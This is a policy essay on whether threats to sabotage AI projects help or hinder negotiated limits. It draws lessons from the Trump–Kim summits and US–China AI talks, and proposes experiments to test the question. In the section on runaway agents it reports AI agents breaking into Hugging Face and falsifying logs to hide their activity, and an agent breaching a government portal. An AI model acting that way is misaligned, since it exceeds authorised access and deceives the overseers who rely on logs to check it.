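No sitting American president had met a North Korean leader before 2018. Kim accepted a meeting without much preparation, signed a vague statement, and worked to save the summit when Trump cancelled it, as we would expect if he mainly wanted the prestige.

If Kim wanted prestige, he should also have welcomed more meetings, but he refused them in 2025 and 2026. Koh Yu-hwan, a professor emeritus at Dongguk University, told AFP that Kim probably saw no reason to serve as a photo opportunity for Trump. Lim Eul-chul of Kyungnam University thinks Kim concluded after Hanoi that the United States was untrustworthy whichever party governed it (both in The Standard, *Why Kim didn't meet Trump, despite the hype*, 2026). Prestige may still matter to him, since a second series of summits would raise his standing less than the first did, and he now wants Washington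 to recognise North Korea as a nuclear power.

The completed missile and Moon's mediation best explain the timing, and the wish for a summit explains why Kim accepted such a thin agreement. Of the five causes, military threats have the weakest direct evidence. The causes could also have reinforced one another, and without North Korean records nobody can say how much each contributed.

### What carries over to threats against AI projects

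A threat to sabotage AI projects could lead, as in Korea, to a meeting that sets no limit on the programs that prompted the threat. Leaders can agree within a day to meet, but to agree on a limit they must settle which activities stop, who checks, and what each side receives. Trump went to Singapore with none of this settled, and at Hanoi the two governments were still arguing about which sites a deal would cover.

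The test pause also suggests a risk for AI negotiators. A government might offer to halt large training runs just after completing the run it wanted, when it would lose little by stopping. A rival that accepted a mutual freeze would then be left with less capable AI, and might think that its threat had worked. Negotiators would have to ask what the other side still expected to gain from the activity it was giving up. The halt would also be harder to verify than a pause in nuclear tests, because training runs don't produce seismic signals.

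A sabotage threat could more easily avoid the vagueness of Trump's, because it could name the one activity it covered. A threat that specific would also be easier to believe than "fire and fury", which Kim could dismiss partly because his artillery can reach millions of people in and around Seoul.

The main difference from the AI case is that the United States was threatening a small, poor state. China and Russia joined the unanimous Security Council votes against North Korea in 2017, and most of North Korea's trade was with China. No coalition could isolate China like that, and China can veto any Security Council resolution. China could also respond to sabotage by attacking American data centres, whereas North Korea had no similar way to attack the American nuclear programme. If threats gave Washington so little control over Kim's arsenal, they will probably give it less over Chinese AI.

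An AI agreement with China would be easier in some ways than a nuclear agreement with North Korea. The United States demanded that North Korea disarm while keeping thousands of warheads itself, whereas limits on AI could bind both the United States and China. China would also keep its nuclear weapons, about 620 warheads by SIPRI's estimate, so its leaders would have less reason than Kim to fear being overthrown after complying.

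Washington would have less to offer Beijing in other ways. Kim prized being photographed with an American president, but Chinese leaders meet American presidents regularly. Kim also wanted relief from Security Council sanctions, while Beijing would want changes in American policy on chips and trade, which American companies and legislators would have reasons to oppose.

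## Pressure and AI talks between the United States and China

The United States puts heavy pressure on China's AI industry, mainly by restricting sales of advanced chips, and since 2024 the two governments have held occasional talks about the risks of AI. Neither is known to have threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects in that time, so this period does not directly show how such threats affect negotiations. It is still the best evidence of how the two governments combine pressure with negotiation.

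### Chip controls and other pressure

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the department restricted those too. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly.

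Trump has both tightened and loosened chip controls. His administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and released it in July. That December he agreed to license the more powerful H200 in return for a share of the revenue, which NCUSCR (2026), a paper from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, calls a "chip tax". Then on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where they had been renting computing power. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the AI talks with Beijing, so his department was working on both the controls and the talks.

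American companies and officials accuse Chinese companies of getting round these limits. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used answers from OpenAI's model to train its own. By late 2026 American investigators were looking into possible chip smuggling by an executive linked to Megaspeed International. Bessent criticised the Commerce Department for leaving the company off a trade blacklist. China's foreign ministry called the related spying accusations "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

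Beijing has applied pressure of its own by restricting exports of rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need, and by investigating American chip companies. It agreed to end those investigations in the trade truce of November 2025, and Washington cut some tariffs (The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025)).

Chip controls do not amount to a sabotage threat, because they leave a rival's existing data centres running and the rival does not risk an attack by refusing to negotiate. The shortage they cause develops over years, which gives Chinese factories time to fill part of it. Neither government is publicly known to have damaged the other's AI facilities, although a successful covert operation might never become public.

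### From Geneva to Shenzhen

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold AI talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and both sides called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang 2024, *Talks open window for cooperation*). The two governments later agreed to a second round, while Beijing complained of "illegal unilateral sanctions" (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*). That round never took place. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify this.

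Trump's officials held no AI talks with China for more than a year after he returned to office. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue, which China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, though Trump and Bessent had confirmed it informally.

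Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first session in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments published almost matching commitments to a dialogue and to a communication channel for incidents. The American version refers to "super intelligence", or SI, and the Chinese version to "AI" (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for artificial intelligence, so the phrase does not mean that the governments have agreed on anything about machines vastly better than humans. Beijing said that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

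Describing his hopes for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other to serious incidents (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)).

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

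The September texts also included a promise to hold another exchange under the dialogue in November. Neither government appears to have published results from such a session, so Bessent's interview and the leaders' remarks are the main public outcome.

### What the two governments have agreed

| Subject | Commitment | Where it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use them | Official account of the leaders' meeting | How either side would check |
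| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Both governments' summit texts | Any goal beyond discussion |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Set up a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' summit texts | What counts as an incident, and who runs the channel |
| Model testing, November 2026 | Expected exchange of good practice | Bessent's speech | Which tests, and whether to share results |
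| Military decisions, November 2026 | Humans stay involved | Bessent's interview | What counts as a "major" action |

None of these commitments limits how capable companies can make their AI systems. A government could notify its rival of every serious accident and still let its companies train larger models. The two governments could also exchange test methods without requiring developers to hold back models that fail. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

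The military understanding restricts how armed forces use AI, but it is the vaguest of the five. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions that SI makes" and then of "major military actions". A drone choosing its own target would fall under the first phrase but perhaps not the second. The difference could soon matter in practice, because the American war secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.

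VOA also notes that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Yet the American, Chinese and Russian leaders published a declaration in Shenzhen, which repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). The American and Chinese leaders could have put the AI commitment in writing on the same trip. They may have disagreed over the wording, or the commitment may have mattered less to them than Bessent suggested.

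### Neither side offers to slow down

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. After the Shenzhen meeting, he told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". When CNBC asked Bessent how Washington could cooperate with China on military AI and still win the race, he said these were separate matters and that "we must stay ahead" in the race.

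Bessent justified this partly as self-defence. He said that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, and that the best protection was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. But the agents that carried out the year's best-known attack, on the AI platform Hugging Face in July, were built with OpenAI's models.

Chinese officials put their position more softly. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, said in May that the two countries should cooperate "to promote the development and improve the governance of AI". The NCUSCR paper cites the Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 as evidence of Beijing's emphasis on developing its digital economy. In September 2026 the foreign ministry criticised Amodei's call for slower development. In these statements, China neither explicitly rules out slowing down nor offers to do so.

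### Did pressure produce the talks?

If pressure brought Beijing to the table, talks should tend to follow new restrictions, and Beijing should gain something by attending.

| Date | Pressure | Talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad US chip controls | None |
| October–November 2023 | US extends the controls | Leaders agree to hold talks |
| May–August 2024 | Controls continue | Geneva meeting; agreement on a second round |
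| November–December 2024 | US restricts high-bandwidth memory | Leaders' statement on nuclear weapons |
| 2025 | US blocks the H20, then licenses it and the H200; trade truce | None |
| May 2026 | Truce continues | Leaders agree to a new dialogue |
| September 2026 | Governments extend the truce to January 2027 | First session; agreement on an incident channel |
| November 2026 | US restricts remote access to chips | Military understanding in Shenzhen |

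The best example of talks following pressure is from 2023, when Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks a month after Washington tightened its chip export controls. But Washington has changed its chip rules so often that some change would precede almost any meeting. No AI talks followed the December 2024 restrictions for well over a year, and the 2026 dialogue came after a truce and looser limits on chip sales.

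An indirect effect is more plausible. Tariffs, chip controls and Chinese limits on rare earths hurt both economies enough to produce regular trade negotiations, which gave Bessent and He an existing forum for discussing AI. China's Commerce Ministry listed the arrangement for the AI dialogue among ten results of the trade talks, alongside tariff cuts on $30 billion of imports (Li (2026), in *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*). Economic pressure may explain why the AI talks had a venue and two senior officials to lead them, but that does not show that Beijing made concessions on AI to escape the pressure.

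For chip controls to give Washington leverage, it would also have to offer to ease them in return for limits, and it has not done so. In the earlier bargaining model, a rival values a race at 100 and an agreement at 60. Suppose Washington will keep the controls whatever China signs, and they lower both values by 20. The race is then worth 80 and the agreement 40, so the gap is still 40. If Washington promised to lift the controls as part of an agreement, the agreement would be worth 60 and the gap would shrink to 20. The rival would still refuse, but a better offer on other subjects might then persuade it.

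Trump said on 20 November that restrictions on advanced chips would stay, and acknowledged that China would develop its own if it could not buy American ones. Bessent already saw few Chinese orders for the H200, although he thought Chinese chip makers were many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If Chinese companies catch up, an offer to lift the controls will be worth less to Beijing than it is now.

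### Did pressure keep the talks thin?

Pressure may have limited what the talks could achieve. Chen, a Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times, says Washington will not compromise on access to technology or export controls, the issues China truly cares about. He thinks Washington wants "maximum political gain at minimum cost" and global rules that would keep other countries behind. A government that shares this view has little reason to reveal how its companies test their models.

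Some American advice fits Chen's description. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that the talks exclude export controls and consist only of sharing technical practices, with no negotiation. They want to protect a small area of cooperation from larger disputes. But this also excludes the subject on which Washington has most to offer, and Beijing is unlikely to accept burdensome limits without getting something in return.

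Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. VOA reported that he told a panel the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This explanation rests more on rivalry than on chip controls, since a country that thought it could win would be reluctant to stop even without controls.

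Events in November 2026 also count against a strong version of the argument. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rule on remote access to chips, but Xi met Trump three days later and again called for cooperation on AI safety. Beijing evidently kept the chip dispute separate from talks that required little of it. It is much less certain that it would do the same in talks about inspecting its data centres.

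Weak institutions would have kept the talks modest even between friendlier governments. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the failure of the Geneva talks to a mismatch between political and technical delegates. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has a body that both tests models and has authority over national security and industrial policy. Political will is missing too. Neither government is publicly known to have proposed a cap on training in any of these rounds, so there is no known proposal that pressure could have defeated. At most, pressure clearly explains why chips and technology have stayed outside the bargain.

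### Did runaway agents give both sides a shared danger?

The last explanation is that both governments came to fear AI agents that break into foreign systems without their developers' permission. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents penetrated Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Such agents can harm either country, whoever leads the AI race.

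The incident channel is well suited to this danger. Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks such as uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, the Arabic-language news site Arab48 reported. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason for a notice would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country.

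But the incidents cannot have started the dialogue, since Trump and Xi agreed to it in May. By late July officials were already planning a September session led by Bessent, and Triolo expected modest results, such as a definition of a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The incidents probably helped more to shape the agenda and make the dialogue seem urgent.

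The explanation survives this objection if the danger is taken to be the growing power of the models themselves, which the summer's incidents made easier to see. Both governments already feared misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs in May, according to SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Models such as Anthropic's Mythos were also forcing the White House to reconsider its AI policy (QOSHE's *Trump, Xi to huddle in China as AI race heats up* (2026)).

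Mythos complicates this because it is an American model. American officials may see it as a warning of what criminals will soon be able to do, while Chinese officials may see it as a tool for American intelligence agencies. If fear of American hacking helped bring China to the talks, something close to an implicit threat of sabotage had already played a part. No Chinese official is known to have given this reason, and the published agreements cover accidents and risks rather than attacks by the other government.

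The shared danger still explains the content of the September agreement better than chip pressure does. Both countries benefit from warnings about runaway agents, so Washington has no obvious need to restrict China's chips to get them. Promising such warnings also commits each country to little. The shared danger may be far too weak to get the two countries to agree to a halt, even if it was enough to get them to set up a hotline.

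### How the channel could affect suspicions of sabotage

The incident channel could still matter if either government later threatened sabotage. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety China warns that one country could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. If an American company's AI agent escaped and disabled a Chinese data centre, Beijing would have to decide whether the American government had ordered it.

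The earlier example of an unexplained data-centre failure gives a rough idea of how much a notice might reduce suspicion. There, a state thinks its rival is 20 per cent likely to be breaking a promise not to sabotage it, and a serious failure raises that estimate to 56 per cent. Suppose that a runaway agent can cause such failures, that an honest rival would report the accident 80 per cent of the time, and that a cheating rival would falsely report one as cover 40 per cent of the time. A notice then cuts the estimate to 38 per cent. Silence raises it to 79 per cent, so a channel can make suspicion worse if the rival does not use it.

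| Chance that an honest rival reports | Chance that a cheating rival reports | Suspicion after a notice | Suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 38% | 79% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

These figures are invented, but the second row shows a practical problem. An honest government can report only the accidents it knows about, so if its companies tell it about half of them, its notices will do little to reassure its rival. Triolo says that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, then a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to do the work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found in September that neither the threshold nor the kind of notice was clear. Trump says he and Xi both want "moderate regulations," which could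 include reporting rules, but he has not said whether they would.

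## How researchers could test whether threats help or hinder limits

A single history of talks between two governments cannot show what would have happened without threats. Researchers could compare many disputes to see whether agreement follows more often when one side makes a threat. But governments probably threaten more often in disputes that are already going badly, and this selection effect would distort the comparison.

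### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes over limits on some dangerous technology, 60 are hard because the two governments distrust each other and want very different things. The other 40 are easy. One government threatens the other in 50 of the hard disputes and 10 of the easy ones.

| | Agreements after a threat | Agreements without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disputes | 10 of 50 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
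| Easy disputes | 8 of 10 (80%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| All disputes | 18 of 60 (30%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |

A threat raises the chance of agreement by ten percentage points in both hard and easy disputes. But the disputes with threats were mostly hard and those without were mostly easy, so a researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that threats make agreement less likely. A fair comparison applies both sets of rates to the same mix of disputes. If the government threatened its rival in all 100 disputes, 44 would end in agreement, and if it never did, 34 would.

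The error can also make threats look better than they are. If the two column headings were swapped, threats would make agreement ten points less likely in both kinds of dispute, but would still seem to help because the overall agreement rate would be 55 per cent with threats and 30 per cent without. This could happen if governments mostly threatened rivals who were about to give way anyway.

Sorting disputes by difficulty works only if researchers judge how difficult each dispute was before any threat. Critics say sabotage threats create hostility and strengthen hardliners, which would turn easy disputes into hard ones. Suppose all 100 disputes start out easy, and threats in 50 of them make 20 of those 50 hard but have no other effect. At the no-threat rates above, 23 of the 50 threatened disputes end in agreement, compared with 35 of the other 50. A researcher who classified the disputes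 afterwards would find that the threatened ones reached agreement at the no-threat rate for their difficulty, and would wrongly conclude that threats had no effect.

### Why believable threats can look like failures

Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 58 crises in which a state threatened to defend another, and judged that the threat worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed most of the same crises, but accepted only ten as real tests of deterrence and found at most two successes. Fearon (2002) argued in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that how the cases were chosen could explain much of the difference between their findings.

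Huth and Russett agreed with Lebow and Stein on what deterrence meant but not on how to establish a government's intentions. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as official statements and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted stronger evidence that each side seriously meant to fight, so they excluded many crises in which the threats were not very believable. Fearon argues that threats should usually fail in the crises that remained.

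His reasoning starts with audience costs, the domestic penalty a government faces for backing down. A government that expects little resistance may start a confrontation hoping for an easy gain, but one that expects its rival to fight and starts a confrontation anyway must want the prize badly. The rival's threats will then be believable, but they will probably fail because the government took them into account before it started.

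In 1914, Austria-Hungary expected Serbia to resist its ultimatum, so the Serbian mobilization was believable and changed nothing. In 1903, Germany was using gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela and did not expect the United States to object. American naval movements and veiled warnings led Germany to accept arbitration, although it was doubtful that President Theodore Roosevelt was willing to go to war.

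The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government is tempted on 100 occasions to start a project that its rival considers unacceptable. If it doubts that the rival would sabotage the project, it starts all 100 and abandons 80 when the rival warns it. If it believes the threat from the beginning, it starts only 20 and abandons five. Warnings then succeed 80 per cent of the time when the government doubted the threat and 25 per cent when it believed it, even though belief leaves fewer projects running (15 instead of 20). A list of crises would therefore miss the main success of a sabotage threat, which is the projects that nobody starts.

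A rival that doesn't pursue a project may never have wanted it, so supporters of threats can't count every quiet year as a success. Fearon recommends tracing the choices that "make cases of nothing into cases of something", which means studying governments that considered a challenge but decided against it, as well as those that went ahead.

### Nuclear programmes that never started

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for this kind of hidden success. American laws passed in the late 1970s gave states reason to believe they would face sanctions if they sought nuclear weapons. Sanctions have since failed to stop programmes already under way, which makes the policy look ineffective. Miller argues that governments that depended on the United States for trade or protection foresaw the sanctions and never started a weapons programme. Those that went ahead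 were inward-looking regimes with less to lose.

Nicholas Miller tested the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. According to a Brown University profile of him, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since.

That decline could have other causes. In an International Security Studies Forum roundtable on Miller's later book, critics pointed to the Soviet Union's role and to the tighter controls that nuclear suppliers adopted in the mid-1970s. Comparing dependent with independent states helps to answer the critics, because export controls should have discouraged both. But the states that depended most on American protection may also have depended most on American nuclear technology, so the comparison doesn't settle the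 question. Another reviewer, Julia MacDonald, found Miller's emphasis on sanctions convincing.

His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), allows an exception for nuclear programmes already under way. It uses the cases of Pakistan and Taiwan to argue that a believable threat can stop such a programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. By this logic, a declared sabotage threat would most affect a rival that had not expected it, but Beijing may already expect some American sabotage. China also depends on the United States far less than Taiwan did.

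Miller's evidence better supports the claim that threats deter governments than the claim that threats lead to negotiated limits, because a government can quietly decide not to start a programme without letting in inspectors or receiving any promise in return.

### Coded datasets and matched cases

Sechser's collection of 210 threats cannot show whether threats help, because it leaves out disputes in which nobody made one. To answer this question, researchers would have to list every occasion when two governments might have limited a dangerous technology, including those when they held no talks. For each, they would record how hostile relations already were, whether either side threatened the other, whether it offered an assurance, and what limits followed.

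Researchers would also need a finer measure than success or failure. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (Danilovic, 2001), whose dataset covers 1895 to 1985, added compromise as a midpoint. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021), a research proposal on stopping nuclear programmes, would count each policy's unintended dangers as well as its successes. For AI, a cap should not count as a success if the government that signed it then hid a project.

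Statistical methods can correct for some selection, but the choice of method matters. *Strategy and Selection in International Relations* (Signorino 2002) examined how the usual corrections relate to models in which each government anticipates the other's choices. Signorino and Tarar (2006) then fitted a model of strategic choice to deterrence cases from two earlier studies. They found that increases in many factors could raise the chances of success or war over one range and lower them over another. Sabotage threats could follow a similar pattern if moderate threats led to talks and severe ones drove projects into hiding. A method that assumed a steady trend might average the two and find no effect.

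Governments have rarely negotiated limits on a technology, and nuclear-armed rivals have done so even less often. With so few cases, how researchers classify one doubtful case could change a study's result.

A small number of well-matched cases may therefore be more informative. Researchers would look for disputes that were alike until a government made a threat in one of them, then compare what happened next. For example, comparing the Soviet Union before and after NATO's 1979 missile decision keeps the country and the weapons constant, but Gorbachev's arrival makes it hard to tell whether the missiles led to the treaty. Researchers can also match cases only on what they can observe. If a government threatened one rival and spared another because of secret intelligence about their intentions, the two cases would look alike but differ in those intentions.

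### Tracing decisions in the archives

Official records can show whether leaders discussed a threat, what they thought it meant, and whether they changed their policy before or after it. Captured recordings provided this kind of evidence about Iraq's fear of inspectors. Researchers can use such records to distinguish between explanations that predict the same result, but they can't learn much from one case about how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

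Taiwan's case shows how much researchers' conclusions can depend on which records they have. Carnegie Endowment (2007), a study of declassified American records, describes how the State Department drafted the reply it wanted from Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo. In April 1977 he accepted the basic American demands, including the closure of a research reactor. A historian whose records ended there would report a success. But in late summer 1978 inspectors found signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme, and Washington increased the pressure. Chiang complained that it was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". As of 2007, his 1977 reply was not yet available, and the reasons for the 1978 inspection were still classified.

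Researchers may never see the records that would show how Beijing reacted to an American threat, even after decades. Interviews with former officials can fill some gaps, but those officials have reasons to present themselves as unafraid or prudent.

### Experiments on citizens and officials

Survey experiments avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning which participants read about a threat. The published experiments on American and Chinese citizens did this for territorial and military confrontations, and researchers could easily write a version about data centres.

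Experiments on officials would be more relevant, since the public never hears private threats, but much harder to run. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, recruited 15 to 20 senior officials for each of three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Even with 60 officials, half of whom read about a threat, a study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in support for an agreement only if the true difference were at least about 36 percentage points. Serving officials may also give their government's position instead of their own view, and independent researchers would probably struggle to survey Chinese officials about American sabotage.

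### What models and forecasts can add

Formal models, such as RAND's prisoner's dilemma and Root's sabotage game, can identify what to measure, though they cannot show how real governments behave. In the bargaining model used earlier, the rival's decision depends on how likely it thinks sabotage is to succeed (*s*) and how likely it thinks it is to suffer harm even if it complies (*q*), so an experiment should ask players to estimate both.

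Expert forecasts are quick to collect, but they can mislead in the same way as the raw comparison. A forecaster who knew every figure in the worked example would correctly put the chance of agreement at 30 per cent if a government makes a threat and 55 per cent if it does not, because a threat suggests that the dispute is hard. The forecaster would not be claiming that threats do harm, though readers would probably think so. It would be better to specify the dispute in advance and ask how the chance of agreement would differ with and without a threat if a coin toss decided whether to make one.

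Forecasters could predict the results of an experiment on threats before it runs, which would show whose understanding of threats was more accurate. No one can check a forecast about a real threat if nobody makes that threat.

### What the AI games have tested

In wargames and tabletop exercises, people play governments and respond to each other's moves. The longest-running AI example is Intelligence Rising, in which teams typically represent AI companies and governments such as the United States and China. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. It reports that advanced AI typically leads to a race, that cooperation is very difficult, and that good outcomes almost always require it. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments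 in the games that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. This resembles what MAIM's proponents expect, but in these games it follows a race that nobody managed to limit.

A game played in Paris by 12 people shows why such results are hard to interpret. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. So the link between pressure and hostility came at least partly from whoever set the odds. The game ended with an AI system escaping control and killing everyone. The game's creators told TIME that it is a flawed tool for predicting the future, and their aim in Paris was to convey urgency.

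RAND has run a series of exercises on the arrival of AGI. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of a scenario in which players advised the American president during a worldwide cyberattack by runaway AI agents. The players recommended incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the agents themselves. In another scenario from the series, described by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) in *Infinite Potential*, players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Players' beliefs affected what they recommended, but they held those beliefs before the exercises began, so the exercises cannot show what would have changed their minds.

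In *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas (2024) ran a crisis game about Taiwan at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, with participants from government, the armed forces, industry and academia. The game tested how players would use a new AI tool during the crisis, not whether they would limit AI.

None of the published descriptions of the games mentions randomly choosing which teams faced a sabotage threat. Abecassis saw teams sabotage each other in some games, but those games don't show whether threats help or hinder limits, because the players chose when to sabotage. The 43 games could have supported a rough comparison if half had included a threat from the start.

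### A feasible experiment

A study could borrow the format of these games and change only the threat. Teams of three would play the government of a country with a strong AI industry, with players as leader, security chief and science minister. Their rival's messages would be scripted so that every team received the same wording. Researchers would assign each team at random to one of three groups.

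| Arm | Message from the rival government |
|---|---|
| No threat | Offers an equal cap on large training runs, with inspections on both sides |
| Threat | Makes the same offer, and says it will disrupt any project above the cap |
| Threat with assurance | Makes the same offer and threat, and promises to leave projects below the cap alone. An outside panel would investigate suspected breaches, and the rival would forfeit chips held in a third country if it broke its word |

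In each of several turns, the team would divide a budget among declared data centres, concealed ones and protection. The message would arrive after the second turn. The players would then argue, and the leader would sign or refuse. A team that signed would give inspectors a list of its sites, and the researchers would know whether the list was complete.

The main outcome would be whether a team signed *and* declared every site. Counting signatures alone would repeat the mistake of judging Taiwan by its 1977 promises. The researchers would also record spending on concealed sites, the players' estimates of *s* and *q*, and each player's private vote before and after the discussion. If the security chief's view carried more weight in the threat arms, that would support the argument about hardliners. The researchers could also count projects above the cap that teams never started, which they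 cannot do with historical datasets.

Half the teams in each arm would read that the rival had broken earlier promises, and the other half would read that it had kept them. This split would recreate the hard and easy disputes of the worked example, but difficulty would no longer be linked to threats.

The number of teams needed depends on the size of the effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose that 40 per cent of teams reach the main outcome without a threat, and that the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent. They would need three tests to compare each arm with the other two, so they should require stronger evidence from each test to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent. The standard formula gives 126 teams per arm. Recruiting 130 per arm, to allow for a few dropouts, would take 390 teams, or 1,170 people. Detecting a rise from 45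 to 55 per cent would take about 520 teams per arm, or nearly 4,700 people in total.

Officials alone could not fill that many places. A sensible compromise would be to recruit most players from people with management or policy experience, in several countries including China, and add perhaps 20 teams of current or former officials. Twenty teams would be too few to estimate an effect, but transcripts of their discussions could reveal considerations that the other players did not raise.

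The background briefing is the part most likely to bias the result. Telling players that sabotage usually destroys a project would assume a premise of the leverage argument that critics reject, while telling them that it causes only short delays would favor the critics. A supporter and a critic of MAIM should agree on the briefing and write down their predictions before anyone plays. In the assurance arm, the outside panel might make the agreement more attractive even without a threat. A fourth arm, with the panel and no threat, would separate the two effects but require about a third more players.

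Miller (2019) gives a practical reason to include assurance. He recommends that Washington give states prompt and meaningful sanctions relief when they strike a bargain, so that sanctions remain useful against nuclear programmes. If assurance made little difference even in a game, the case for pairing it with threats would be much weaker.

Players in a game lasting an afternoon do not risk their careers or their country. They also cannot build up an agency whose budget depends on the threat, so the argument about such agencies will still need historical evidence. A positive result would show that threats can push people towards limits with inspections under controlled conditions, but not that a threat from Washington would work on the Politburo.

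### Observations that would separate the two views

Many events that people might cite as evidence fit both views. A summit could follow a threat without producing any limit, and a government would guard its data centres more closely whether the threat had made it cautious or defiant. Talks on strict limits could also fail with or without a threat if civilian and military AI are too entangled to monitor without exposing secrets, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues.

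Mueller's chapter adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what the technology can do. Researchers should therefore look for evidence of changed beliefs, such as new arguments in internal debates, as well as changes in policy. The observations below would favour one view over the other, provided researchers compared them with similar disputes in which nobody made a threat.

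| Where to look | Predicted only if threats help | Predicted only if threats hinder |
|---|---|---|
| First months after a believable threat | The target offers inspections that it had previously refused, under the same leaders | The target withdraws from technical talks that it had previously attended |
| AI facilities | The target declares more sites and accepts chip tracking | Chips disappear from known sites, and companies stop publishing their models |
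| Internal debates | Officials who favour limits cite the danger of sabotage and win over undecided colleagues | Opponents of limits cite the threat, and security agencies take over the negotiations |
| After the threat fades | Interest in limits falls | Talks resume and inspectors gain access |
| Agencies in the threatening state | Leaders trade away sabotage programmes to get a deal | Agencies demand larger sabotage programmes as the price of a deal |
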